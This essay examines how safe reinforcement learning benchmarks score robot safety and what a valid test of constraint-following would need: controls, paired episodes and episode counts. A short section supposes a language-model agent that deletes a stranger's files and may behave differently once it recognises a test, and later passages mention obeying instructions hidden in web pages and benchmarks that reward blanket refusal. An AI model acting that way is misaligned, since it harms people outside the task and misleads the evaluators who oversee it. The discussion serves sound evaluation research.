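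Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this with Safety-Gymnasium's simple Point robot. They rewarded it for moving around, because a robot trained only to avoid cost would probably have learned to do nothing. After training, they varied its mass and friction between half and one and a half times their original values, in 64 combinations. They also trained robots whose actions were part random, to see whether practice with disturbances would help. These are the costs when random noise made up 0 or 29 per cent of each action during training:

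| Hazards | Limit | Average cost, no noise | Worst cost, no noise | Average cost, 29% noise | Worst cost, 29% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One zone | 5 | 316.7 | 805.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Five zones | 8 | 268.6 | 862.6 | 18.1 | 95.7 |
| Eight zones, eight vases | 25 | 89.3 | 536.9 | 168.2 | 859.0 |

The averages cover all 64 combinations, and the worst cost comes from the combination that was hardest for that robot. Training with noise helped enormously with a single zone. With five zones it helped a lot, but not enough to keep the robot within the limit, and in the most crowded task the robot trained with noise did worse. Zubia and colleagues warn that the figures come from one batch of robots, so they can't show which amount of noise is best, but they do show that robots can learn safe behaviour for one set of physics and lose it under another. On the two harder tasks, none of the robots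 in their tables stayed within the limit even on average, whichever of three kinds of disturbance they had trained with.

These robots were meant to act as guides, taking over from a new "student" robot whenever it got into trouble while learning to reach goals. A guide trained with 29 per cent noise on the five-zone task kept its student, a heavy robot with low friction, almost entirely safe from the start. The guide from the one-zone task was reliable on its own but protected its student very poorly in the hardest conditions. A policy that is safe when in control throughout may be unable to rescue a robot from situations that another policy creates.

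A more common way to prepare for unknown physics is domain randomisation, which trains the robot in many simulators with different settings. As, Qu and colleagues (*SPiDR*, 2025) point out that this can underestimate the real cost, partly because the constraint applies to the average cost across all the simulators. If a policy has a cost of 5 in half of them and 45 in the other half, it passes with an average of 25, even though its cost will be 45 if the real robot behaves like the second half.

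Their method adds a penalty during training wherever the simulators disagree about what will happen next:

training cost = c + β · v

Here c is the ordinary cost, v is the variance of the simulators' predictions and β sets the degree of caution. A robot trained this way avoids manoeuvres with uncertain results, such as those that might make it stumble. As and colleagues prove that the real robot will then satisfy the constraints if the penalty is large enough to cover the mismatch between simulation and reality. They also report that the method satisfied the constraints on two real robotic platforms without training on them. However, the robot may also avoid manoeuvres that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

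The proviso matters because v measures only the kinds of uncertainty that somebody thought to simulate. If every simulator models a dry floor, their predictions may agree with one another but be wrong for a wet floor.

### New limits and new constraints

A standard policy never receives the limit as an input, so Tomilin and colleagues' experiment with three limits tests the training method. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agent receives its budget, but it was trained on budgets between 0 and 30, so a test within that range checks whether it can use a familiar input.

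The constraint can also be an input. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), Lou, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent a sentence at the start of each episode specifying which hazard to avoid. One of their robot tasks has four types of danger zone, and only the type specified in the sentence counts as unsafe. The agent therefore needs different routes across the same floor depending on the sentence, which makes this a much better test of whether behaviour depends on the constraint than a fixed cost function is.

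An agent can still avoid violations in this test without using the sentence that states the constraint. One grid layout is full of lava, apart from a single winding path. If the sentence prohibits lava, the agent has to stay on the path, and if it prohibits water or grass, the agent can walk straight across. With the full method, the agent committed an average of 3.2 violations per episode, but an agent that ignored the sentence and always kept to the path would have committed none. Showing that the sentence makes a difference would require checking that the agent takes the short cut when lava is allowed. Each task also draws on a pool of only 20 constraints, so success would show that an agent can switch between constraints it has practised, which is easier than obeying a prohibition it has never met.

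### From a test to the real world

For language-model agents, the important change can be from a test to reality, because they may behave differently if their instructions describe the situation as real. Suppose a tester tells an agent that it is in a simulation, and the agent deletes a stranger's files to finish its task. It might also delete real files, or it might have deleted these only because the tester said it was in a simulation.

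The tester could repeat the run in a sealed copy of the system and this time tell the agent that the files are real. If the agent still deletes them, either the harm to the stranger made no difference or the agent didn't believe the new statement. If it leaves them alone, it may have learned to avoid harming people, or it may have recognised a test, in which case its restraint might not carry over to real use.

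## From a benchmark score to a safety claim

Suppose a paper reports that a robot has an average cost of 22 under a limit of 25, and a reader concludes that the robot respects constraints. The conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The score is repeatable, so running the experiment again would also give a cost below the limit.
2. The cost captures the harm, which it doesn't if the robot can knock over a vase for free.
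3. The limit captures the requirement, which an average can't do if a single bad episode is unacceptable.
4. The low cost comes from avoiding violations while doing the task, and not from standing still.
5. The behaviour holds in use, where the floor may be more slippery or the sensors less accurate.

The reader needs all five premises to get from the score to the safety claim. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Evidence for one premise also tends to be useless for the others. Training a hundred robots instead of three would give a much better estimate of the average cost, but the benchmark would still assign no cost to the vase. The robot may steer round every danger zone it meets, but the score alone doesn't justify believing that it will.

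Repeatability is the easiest premise to check, because we can do so without deciding what counts as harm or where the robot will work. It is also less well supported than one might expect.

### The same method in different code

Ji and colleagues released SafePO, a library of algorithms, alongside Safety-Gymnasium. To check the library, they ran four constrained methods on ten tasks and compared the results with those from other implementations of the same methods. On PointGoal1, where a simple robot drives to goals, the cost limit was 25. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 37.5 (1.50 times the limit) in SafePO and about 19 (0.77 times the limit) in Safety Starter Agents, OpenAI's code. The same method on the same task therefore exceeded the limit in one implementation and stayed well under it in the other. OpenAI's version also earned more return, 66 per cent of PPO's compared with 47 per cent for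 SafePO's version, so its lower cost did not come from doing less of the task.

PointGoal1 is not an isolated case. These are the numbers of tasks on which one version of a method met the limit and another version broke it:

| Method | Versions compared | Tasks with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 3 of 10 |
| FOCOPS | 2 | 2 of 10 |
| CPO | 3 | 4 of 10 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 8 of 10 |

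Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since Ji and colleagues say they followed each original paper strictly and compared their code line by line with well-known open-source versions.

Some disagreement is built into the Lagrangian methods. They push cost towards the limit, so even a faultless version might finish slightly above it about as often as slightly below. If every verdict were a coin toss, two versions would disagree on half the tasks and three versions on three quarters. TRPO-Lagrangian's disagreement on eight out of ten tasks is about what coin tosses would give. "Pass" or "fail" is therefore a poor summary of the final cost when a method aims for the limit.

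Other gaps are far too big for this explanation. In a task where a humanoid robot must stay below a speed limit, SafePO's version of TRPO-Lagrangian earned 72 per cent of PPO's return at 2.38 times the cost limit. OpenAI's version had almost no cost but earned only 5 per cent of PPO's return. A third version earned 71 per cent at 0.79 times the cost limit. So whether the same method stayed within the limit, and how much return it earned, depended on the implementation.

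Ji and colleagues summarise each version by dividing its mean return by its mean cost across the ten tasks. SafePO's version of PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 and OpenAI's scores 0.41, even though SafePO's breaks the cost limit on three tasks and OpenAI's on two. The ratio keeps rising as cost falls further below the limit, and a very low cost on one task can make up for a violation on another. An agent that earned 1 per cent of PPO's return at 1 per cent of the cost limit would score 1.0, higher than anything in the comparison.

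### Luck and tuning

Results also vary between runs of the same code. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's initial weights, so runs with different seeds produce different policies.

Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks, and calculated how the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final score narrows as seeds are added. Averaged over methods, tasks, and reward and cost, the interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. With ten seeds it was about ±5 per cent on the Goal and Circle tasks, but still around ±30 per cent on three others.

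These are averages, so they are only a rough guide to any particular result. For a cost of 22, they would give an interval of about 13 to 31 with three seeds and about 17 to 27 with five. Both intervals include the limit of 25, so neither would show that the method's mean cost is below it. To show that, the interval would have to extend less than 14 per cent to either side of 22.

By the same arithmetic, both verdicts for PointGoal1 are doubtful, since each rests on about three seeds. An interval of plus or minus 40 per cent around 37.5 starts at 22.5, and one around 19 ends at about 27. Neither version would have clearly passed or failed, so it is hard to know how much of the difference between them comes from the code.

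Using only a few seeds can also hide the problem. On two CRAX tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

Training with more seeds shows whether a method meets the limit on average, but not whether any one robot does. Suppose five training runs produce robots with average costs of 12, 18, 22, 26 and 32. The mean of 22 is within the limit, but two of the five robots exceed it. Training a thousand more would give a very precise estimate of the mean, but it wouldn't make the robots more alike, and roughly two in five would presumably still exceed the limit. People who will be near one of these robots therefore need that robot's own test results.

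Tuning affects rankings more than it affects compliance, at least in CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip, which limits each update, from 0.3 to 0.1 in three constrained methods on the task of pushing a block to a goal. The methods' rewards rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS. The clip has nothing to do with safety, but at the original setting FOCOPS would have looked like the best of the four at pushing blocks safely.

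Cost was steadier, staying close to the limit for PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS in most of the settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried. That is reassuring about the size of the cost, but a small change could still move it across the limit and reverse the verdict on whether the agent met the constraint.

A CRAX score cannot confirm a Safety-Gymnasium score either. Tomilin and colleagues point out that the CRAX versions of Goal and Push have more goals and denser hazards.

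More computing can fix much of this, though it can't determine how heavily to penalize an agent for breaking the vase. Tomilin and colleagues ran their whole evaluation on one graphics processor in two weeks, and estimate that the equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. That slowness helps explain why so many older results rest on three seeds.

### Algorithms, policies and deployed systems

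How many premises a paper needs depends on what it claims to have shown. The word "safe" can describe a training algorithm, a trained policy or a system at work in the world:

| What the claim is about | Example | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm on named tasks | "This method reduces cost on these tasks" | 1 |
| A policy in test conditions | "This robot avoids harm on floors like these" | 1 to 4 |
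| A deployed system | "This robot will avoid harm at work" | 1 to 5 |

Many results are of the first kind. Ji and colleagues report that, on six speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98 per cent less cost and 45 per cent less reward than PPO. If the figures are repeatable, the claim is true, whether or not speed limits for simulated robots are a good test of safety.

Even a claim about algorithms can be too broad. Ji and colleagues also write that all the safe algorithms achieve "average episodic costs within the cost_limit for velocity tasks". This is true of each algorithm's average cost over the six tasks, but three of the eight constrained algorithms exceed the limit on at least one task, including TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid task.

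Tomilin and colleagues "call a policy safe when its episodic cost stays below the threshold". This definition is clear and easy to check, but readers will also bring the ordinary meaning of the word, by which a safe robot is one that doesn't hurt anybody. The definition also covers only the finished policy. On CRAX's humanoid speed-limit task, three of the four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked broke the limit during training, although all four finished within it. One of the three was P3O, the method with the most wins in CRAX, which exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average during training.

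Claims about deployed systems tend to appear in introductions, where researchers explain why the subject matters. Ji and colleagues, for example, write that safe reinforcement learning is "instrumental in guaranteeing the dependable operation of intelligent systems" in high-stakes domains. Their experiments don't test this claim about the field's promise.

One recent paper moves from a theorem about a method to advice about deployment. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, study safety filters, which check each action before the robot carries it out. Let a be the action that the policy proposes in state s. A perfect filter φ works like this:

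φ(s, a) = a, if a is safe in state s

φ(s, a) = some safe action, otherwise

An action is safe here if it is certain to leave the robot able to avoid failure forever. Braking in time is safe, and so is driving on while there is still room to brake. A perfect filter blocks only unsafe actions, so it never blocks an action that the best safe policy would take. Oh and colleagues prove that a robot trained and run through such a filter never fails, and that it can collect as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. When they tried this on Safety-Gymnasium, they observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents. They recommend that people "train and deploy RL policies with the most permissive safety filter" available.

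This has advantages over an average cost below 25 because it requires zero failures and its conditions are explicit. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts from a state where safety is possible, and that the way the world responds to actions doesn't change over time. All of these assumptions are harder to satisfy in deployment. For instance, a perfect filter for a car stops being perfect once the brakes have worn. Somebody also has to list the states that count as failures, and that list can leave out the vase too.

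The theorem also applies only to the policy and the filter together. The policy alone may have learned nothing about danger, and may keep proposing to drive into a zone while the filter blocks it each time. That is fine as long as the filter stays in place, but it would be a mistake to call the policy itself safe.

### What reviews of safety benchmarks found

Researchers have begun to review how well safety benchmarks measure safety, though mostly not the benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. The largest review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), examined 210 benchmarks and concluded that such tests are "an inadequate basis for asserting deployment safety".

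Neither Safety Gym nor Safety-Gymnasium is among the 210 benchmarks, most of which test language models. The most similar ones on the list are LaMaSafe, the multi-agent benchmark with constraints written in English; MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which agents can gain reward by behaving unethically; and two tests for self-driving cars. Yu and colleagues stopped adding benchmarks when they no longer found new patterns. That rule is sensible, but a sample with so few reinforcement learning tasks could easily miss problems peculiar to them.

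Several of the review's criticisms don't carry over. It found that 79 per cent of benchmarks rely mainly on the proportion of pass-or-fail results, 89 per cent use a fixed set of test cases and 68 per cent look at a single exchange with the model. Safety Gym counts unsafe steps, generates a new layout for every episode and runs each episode for 1,000 steps. (Pass and fail do come back when a paper reports only the percentage of tasks on which a method was safe.)

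Other criticisms in the review apply fairly well to safe reinforcement learning benchmarks. The review found that 81 per cent of benchmarks test only for risks their designers had already thought of, and every written cost function has the same limitation. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for how they separate them. Safety Gym assigns the same cost of 1 to touching a vase and running into a gremlin.

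Yu and colleagues also recommend multiplying a failure rate by how often the situation arises in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

In one example, the language model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful or toxic ones, so its failure rate was about twice as high on the hateful or toxic requests. Those requests were also nearly three times as common in a large collection of real conversations, which made the estimated frequency of failures about six times as high.

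The equivalent calculation for a robot would multiply the unsafe steps per encounter with a danger zone by the number of encounters in a day. Suppose a cost of 22 comes from 44 encounters, or half an unsafe step per encounter. A robot that meets ten danger zones in a day would then take about five unsafe steps, and one that meets a thousand would take about 500. The benchmark can provide only the number of unsafe steps per encounter, and only if the robot behaves the same way at work.

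*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks for agents built on language models. Its criteria exclude the safe reinforcement learning suites, although it covers MACHIAVELLI as well. It finds that 24 of the 40 report no equivalent of return, so an agent that refused every request would do very well on them.

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the resulting safety rankings using Kendall's W. This statistic is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. Here it was 0.10, so the rankings agreed no better than chance.

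The four benchmarks test for different risks, so this doesn't show that any of them is bad. A model that refuses a user's harmful request may still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Calling a model "the safest" is therefore meaningless unless somebody names the risk. The same is true of training methods, to a lesser degree. In CRAX, FOCOPS did best on the navigation tasks and with the robotic arm, but worst on several tasks where a robot has to walk forward.

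Yu and colleagues also cite *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues on whether AI safety benchmarks "actually measure safety progress". Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. The clip setting in CRAX shows how this could happen in reinforcement learning without any dishonesty. Suppose a paper had introduced a new constrained method and, in passing, lowered the clip to 0.1. Its reward within the cost limit might have been more than double that of older methods, which would have looked like a breakthrough in safe reinforcement learning. Running the older methods with the same clip would have revealed that the gain came from better training in general.

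General ability can make a robot safer. A robot that steers better will enter fewer danger zones, and the people nearby benefit whatever the reason for the improvement. But it would be a mistake to credit the improvement to how the method handles constraints, and then expect the same benefit on a task where better steering doesn't help.

### The case for a test bed

Much of this criticism has a good answer. The suites were built as test beds for comparing optimisation methods, which doesn't require all five premises. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, describe CRAX as "a research and benchmarking platform". Suppose two driving schools send their pupils round a course marked out with traffic cones. Although cones aren't pedestrians, the course can still show which school's pupils hit fewer of them, as long as the results are repeatable and the course is hard enough for bad driving to show.

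The benchmarks' creators also acknowledge limits. Ji and colleagues say that how well their results transfer to complex, safety-critical applications "may be limited", and list moving trained policies onto physical robots as future work. Tomilin and colleagues note that they evaluate safety only through limits on expected total cost.

This is a sound defence of the suites and of papers that use them to compare algorithms. It is weaker for someone choosing an algorithm for a real robot, who needs the ranking to carry over, because in CRAX it doesn't even carry over from driving to walking. Performance doesn't carry over well between kinds of sensor either. In CRAX's main results, the robot receives lists of numbers, such as lidar readings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four methods on images from a camera mounted on the robot, which is closer to how real robots see. On three tasks, all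 four methods earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit. On the other five, no method learned a useful policy, not even PPO, which was trained without a constraint.

The defence also depends on readers seeing the caveats, which are near the end of the papers, while the word "safe" is in the results tables. A later paper may quote a table without the caveats. Readers would be much less likely to mistake PPO-Lagrangian's 96 per cent safety rate in CRAX for a claim about robots and people if the table gave it as "average cost below 25 on 23 of 24 simulated tasks".

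## What a valid test would require

A table headed "average cost below 25" would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether a robot respects constraints. Showing that requires a different kind of test, and its designers must first decide what it should measure.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In the classic paper on the subject, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl say that the question comes up whenever people interpret a test as a measure of a quality that is not "operationally defined", meaning that nobody can measure it directly (quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). Cost in Safety Gym is operationally defined as whatever the software counts, but respect for constraints has no such definition, so anyone who infers it from a low cost needs evidence.

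Developers of language model benchmarks often leave this evidence out. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such benchmarks. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues advise designers to define the property precisely, say which parts of it the test leaves out, measure its components separately and control for other abilities that affect the score.

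Psychologists often check a test by comparing its scores with those of other tests. The scores should agree with tests of the same property (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different properties (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One social bias benchmark agreed better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. As Desai and colleagues point out, weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, since two tests may capture different but legitimate meanings of the same word.

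Comparisons like these need many agents and many tests, and CRAX covers only eight training methods. But with simulated robots, a tester can check more directly by moving the danger zone and watching what the robot does.

### Stating the claim

Testing whether a robot is safe requires first defining "safe". A testable claim might be: "On dry, flat floors, this robot delivers its parcel and steers according to where the danger zones are, and it enters a zone in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes." This claim covers the conditions, task success, constraint dependence and violation rate. Each needs its own measurement, because a robot can do well on one and badly on another.

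The tester should count episodes with any violation if entering a zone is forbidden, and unsafe steps if the requirement is a budget.

### Conflict and a safe solution

The test can show restraint only if the task has tempting policies, which earn more reward than the best compliant policy. The task must also have a safe solution, or the robot can't pass. A designer can show that a safe solution exists by training agents, but can't prove this way that tempting policies exist. On the easiest level of CRAX's Push task, Tomilin and colleagues report that PPO earned 64.5 at a cost of 227.7, while FOCOPS earned 64.3 at a cost of 24.4. So a safe and successful policy exists, at least if the cost limit is 25. But PPO gained almost no reward from about 200 extra units of cost, so these results are no evidence that reward and compliance conflict. On the easiest robotic arm task, PPO earned 205.9 and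 the best compliant method earned 176.6. That looks more like a conflict, but a better training method might find a compliant policy that earns 210. To prove a conflict, the designer needs an upper limit on what compliant policies can earn.

In simple tasks, geometry can show that a constraint rules out the quickest route. If a danger zone covers the direct 10-metre route to the goal and the shortest safe detour is 12 metres, every compliant robot must travel at least 12 metres. For harder tasks, the designer can work backwards. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) choose a policy first, then construct an environment in which it is provably optimal. A safety benchmark would need the same kind of proof, but for the best policy within the cost limit.

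An episode tests whether an agent respects a constraint only if the constraint conflicts with the reward, so it also matters how often that happens. Oh and colleagues note that in their version of the Goal task, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, depending on where the robot starts.

### Four controls

Before testing the robot that they care about, testers should run four others whose behaviour they already understand:

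| Control | Expected result | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward alone | Does the task, breaks the constraint | The constraint may not conflict with the task |
| Idle | No violations, no success | The score rewards inaction, or hazards run into the robot |
| Trained with cost but without hazard sensors | Fails on safety or on success | Robots can pass without detecting hazards |
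| Planner that knows the whole layout, or a hand-built solution | Passes | The test may be impossible |

The robot without hazard sensors has to train without them from the start, because switching off a trained robot's sensors tests only how well it handles sensor failure.

Testers should also check that the robot under test can do the task in easy conditions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboCasa-Shift* for a robot that does chores in a simulated kitchen, such as washing lettuce. They screened 16 chores and kept only the four on which the robot succeeded at least 12 times out of 20. Two other control models succeeded once and twice in 40 attempts, so Wang and colleagues didn't test how disturbances affected them. A similar rule would have excluded the six-legged robots in CRAX that earned about zero reward and still counted as safe. However, results obtained under such a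 rule apply only to tasks that the robot can already do.

### Paired episodes

An agent's behavior depends on a constraint if it would change under a different constraint, so the natural test is to run each episode twice and change only the constraint.

Wang and colleagues built their kitchen experiment from such pairs. Both episodes in a pair had the same objects, starting position and random seed, and differed in one respect, such as the lighting or the camera angle. They needed the same seed because otherwise the robot's actions varied between runs of the same scene. One change of camera angle did not change the overall success rate, yet 8 of the 80 pairs had different outcomes, so four successes must have become failures and four failures must have become successes. Comparing only the two success rates would have missed these changes.

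A changed outcome is weak evidence by itself, since any small disturbance can change the result of a borderline episode. The tester should therefore predict how the robot will respond to each change. A robot that respects the constraint should alter its route to suit the new layout when the tester moves or removes a danger zone, but keep the same route when the tester moves a harmless marker.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that use tools, has sensible rules for making such pairs. Each dangerous scenario has a "safe twin" with a comparable task, about the same complexity and, where possible, the same tools. Only the dangerous element differs. Both scenarios stay in the same data split, so developers can't train an agent on one and test it on the other.

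### When a constraint does no work

An agent can satisfy a rule without ever meeting the situation the rule covers. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) measures how often this happens. In its main example, an agent crossing a frozen lake must reach the goal, avoid the holes, and, if it visits a square labelled "act", later visit one labelled "reset". Two eight-move paths obey all these rules. One visits "act" and then "reset", while the other never visits "act", so the rule about resetting never applies to it.

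To tell the two apart, Bacchiani supposes that resetting is impossible and checks whether the path would still count as a success. If it would, the rule did no work on that path. The vacuity score is

V = 1 − P(the rule did some work, given that the agent succeeded)

and a score of 1 means that the rule never mattered in any successful episode. Bacchiani also calculates the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could achieve. If that is also 1, the fault lies with the environment, because no successful agent could have shown that it follows the rule. If it is 0, as on the frozen lake, the agent had the opportunity and its policy didn't take it.

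In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani also proves that weakening a rule, retraining the agent and comparing the two policies can fail to show whether the rule influenced training. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for satisfying the rules. A policy that always satisfies the strict version also satisfies the weaker one, so it is perfect under both. Training on the weaker version may produce the same policy or a different one, and the difference may depend only on how the algorithm chooses between equally good options.

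The same thing can happen with a cost limit on a task that has no tempting policies. Comparing agents trained with and without the cost signal is therefore informative only if someone has first shown that the constraint and the task conflict.

### Reporting the results

The main result should be the share of episodes in which the robot succeeds without a violation. The report should also show the full distribution of episode costs, for instance as a histogram, because an average or even a measure of the worst tenth leaves out too much.

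It also helps to record where in the episode a failure or violation occurred. In the kitchen experiment, a new camera angle and a slight blur each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. But of the runs that failed only after the change, 19 per cent failed at the first stage of the chore with the new angle, compared with 36 per cent with the blur. For a delivery robot, a violation in the first few steps might mean it started too close to a zone, while one near the goal might mean it took a short cut.

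Testers should run all of this again in conditions that the robot didn't train in, such as slippery floors or less accurate sensors. They should choose these conditions before seeing any results, as Wang and colleagues did, or they may be tempted to keep only those that the robot handles well. They should test mild conditions as well as harsh ones, since more severe disturbances did not always do more damage in the kitchen. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers artificial tasks in which the tester controls how far conditions depart from training and knows the best policy, so the tester can measure how far the robot falls short of that policy in each condition.

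### How many episodes

Suppose that a robot has a probability p of committing a violation in an episode, and that episodes are independent. The chance of n episodes in a row without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n:

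| Episodes, all without a violation | Violation rate that the test supports |
|---|---|
| 128 | Below about 2.3% |
| 300 | Below about 1% |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | Below about one in a million |

The 128 test episodes that Tomilin and colleagues use are reasonable for estimating an average cost, but an agent that violates a constraint in one episode out of 50 could still complete all 128 without a violation. With no violations in n episodes, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3/n. One violation raises the limit to about 4.7/n, which is about 0.16 per cent for a robot with one violation in 3,000 episodes.

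The calculation is easy to misuse. Three thousand episodes on the same ten floors are not 3,000 independent tests of how a robot handles new floors. If developers train 50 robots and pick the one with the cleanest record, they need to test it again on fresh episodes, because some of that record was probably luck. If a danger zone blocks the direct route in only 30 per cent of episodes, then 300 clean episodes include only about 90 in which the robot had a reason to enter a zone. For those episodes, the test supports an upper limit of about 3.3 per cent on the violation rate, not 1 per cent.

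The formula also applies to training runs. If a method produces ten robots from ten seeds and all ten pass, n is 10 and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the method's failure rate. A method that fails in a quarter of its training runs could have produced that result.

### Tests for teams

A test for several robots should also use a task that they can do well only by using information that some of them can't see when they choose. Each robot should sometimes have to hold back.

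The corridor from the earlier example meets neither condition, because a fixed right of way prevents every collision and the same robot always waits. A small change would make it meet both. Suppose each robot has a parcel for the far end in every round, and a coin toss makes one parcel urgent, so that it is worthless unless it goes first. Only robot A learns which parcel is urgent. A can flash a light to tell B, but the light goes out before B reaches the corridor. A round succeeds if both parcels arrive in time and the robots don't collide.

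Under a fixed right of way, the team succeeds in half of the rounds. A robot B without memory can't do better. Each robot has the urgent parcel in half of the rounds, so if B enters first with probability q, it correctly goes first in q/2 of all rounds and correctly waits in (1 − q)/2, which adds up to one half for any q. A team that uses the light properly can succeed every time, and each robot then waits in about half of the rounds.

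This was a calculation about ideal policies, so the tester still has to check what trained teams do. A good way to do this is to compare agents with and without memory, as Tessera and colleagues did. Their information measures could also show whether A's past actions help to predict B's. To find out whether the light is the cause, the tester can then run pairs of episodes, reversing only A's signal, and see whether B changes from waiting to going. The tester can also check that each robot holds back on its own by pairing it with a scripted partner that drives in whenever the partner's parcel is urgent.

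### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A robot has to carry a parcel across a room, either through the middle or along one of the two walls. The middle route is quicker and earns 10, while each wall route earns 8. A danger zone always covers the middle, and driving through a zone takes 40 steps. The claim is the one above, with a violation rate below 1 per cent, so entering a zone is forbidden and the designers train the robot with a cost limit close to zero. They report the result against the usual limit of 25.

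In 128 test episodes, the robot delivers every parcel and its cost is zero. By the usual standard it could hardly do better.

Next the testers run the controls. The robot trained on reward alone takes the middle route, with a return of 10 and a cost of 40, so the constraint conflicts with the task. The idle robot delivers nothing. The planner follows a wall and delivers every parcel safely. But the robot without hazard sensors does too, because it has learned to follow the left wall, where there is never a zone. So a robot can pass this test without detecting hazards.

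The testers add a second zone, which covers the left wall or the right wall with equal probability, so that each floor has exactly one safe route. They run 300 episodes:

| Robot | Parcels delivered | Average cost | Delivered without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward alone | 100% | 40 | 0% |
| Idle | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| No hazard sensors | 100% | 20 | 50% |
| Planner | 100% | 0 | 100% |
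| Robot under test | 100% | 20 | 50% |

The robot under test still has an average cost below 25, and it still delivers every parcel. On the usual score it passes again. But it drives through a danger zone in half of its episodes, and its results are identical to those of a robot that can't detect the zones. (The robot without sensors could have avoided all violations by standing still, but no strategy would let it deliver safely more than half the time.)

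The testers then run 100 pairs of episodes that differ only in which side the second zone is on. The robot under test follows the left wall in all 200 episodes, so it commits a violation in exactly one episode of each pair and never gets both right. A clumsy robot that always heads for the safe route, but clips a zone on half of the floor layouts whichever side the second zone is on, would also deliver safely in 50 per cent of episodes. However, it would get both episodes right in about 50 pairs and both wrong in the rest. The paired results therefore distinguish a robot that needs better steering from one that needs to learn that the position of the zones matters.

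In another set of pairs, the testers remove both zones. The robot under test still follows the left wall, giving up 2 in reward even though there are no zones to avoid. The cost signal affected its training, because the robot trained on reward alone took the middle route. But its finished policy doesn't depend on where the zones are.

The designers train a new robot on the new floors. It delivers all 300 parcels without a violation and changes sides correctly in every pair, which supports the claim for dry floors. The testers also run 300 episodes on a wet floor. The robot skids into a zone in nine of them and spends an average of 36 steps there each time. Its average cost is 9 × 36 / 300, or about 1, which is excellent by the usual standard. But 3 per cent of the episodes contain a violation, so the results do not support the claim for wet floors.

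### Is it worth the trouble?

The extra episodes would take little time to simulate. CRAX can simulate about a million steps per second of its Goal task on one graphics processor, so 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would take a few seconds, plus the time to run the policy. At the 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second that Tomilin and colleagues measured for Safety-Gymnasium, the same episodes would take between 3 and 17 minutes. Training the controls, which are robots without hazard sensors, would take longer. One PPO run on CRAX's robotic arm takes 13 minutes, so training ten controls would take a little over two hours. People would probably spend more time than that building the planners and matched pairs of floors.

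The complaint is much stronger for real robots. If an episode lasts one minute, 3,000 episodes take 50 hours and three million take more than five years. Physical testing of this kind therefore cannot support claims about very rare accidents.

Developers might soon train their robots to pass the new test. Training on thousands of floors with zones in every position would be useful if the robots learned to steer round zones wherever they are, but they might instead learn something peculiar to the test, such as that a zone always moves by exactly one metre. Designers can make this harder by publishing a program that generates floors, rather than a fixed list, and drawing new floors for each evaluation. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses a generator for tasks with known best policies. Generated floors can still share patterns that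 robots could learn, so testers would have to run the controls again from time to time.

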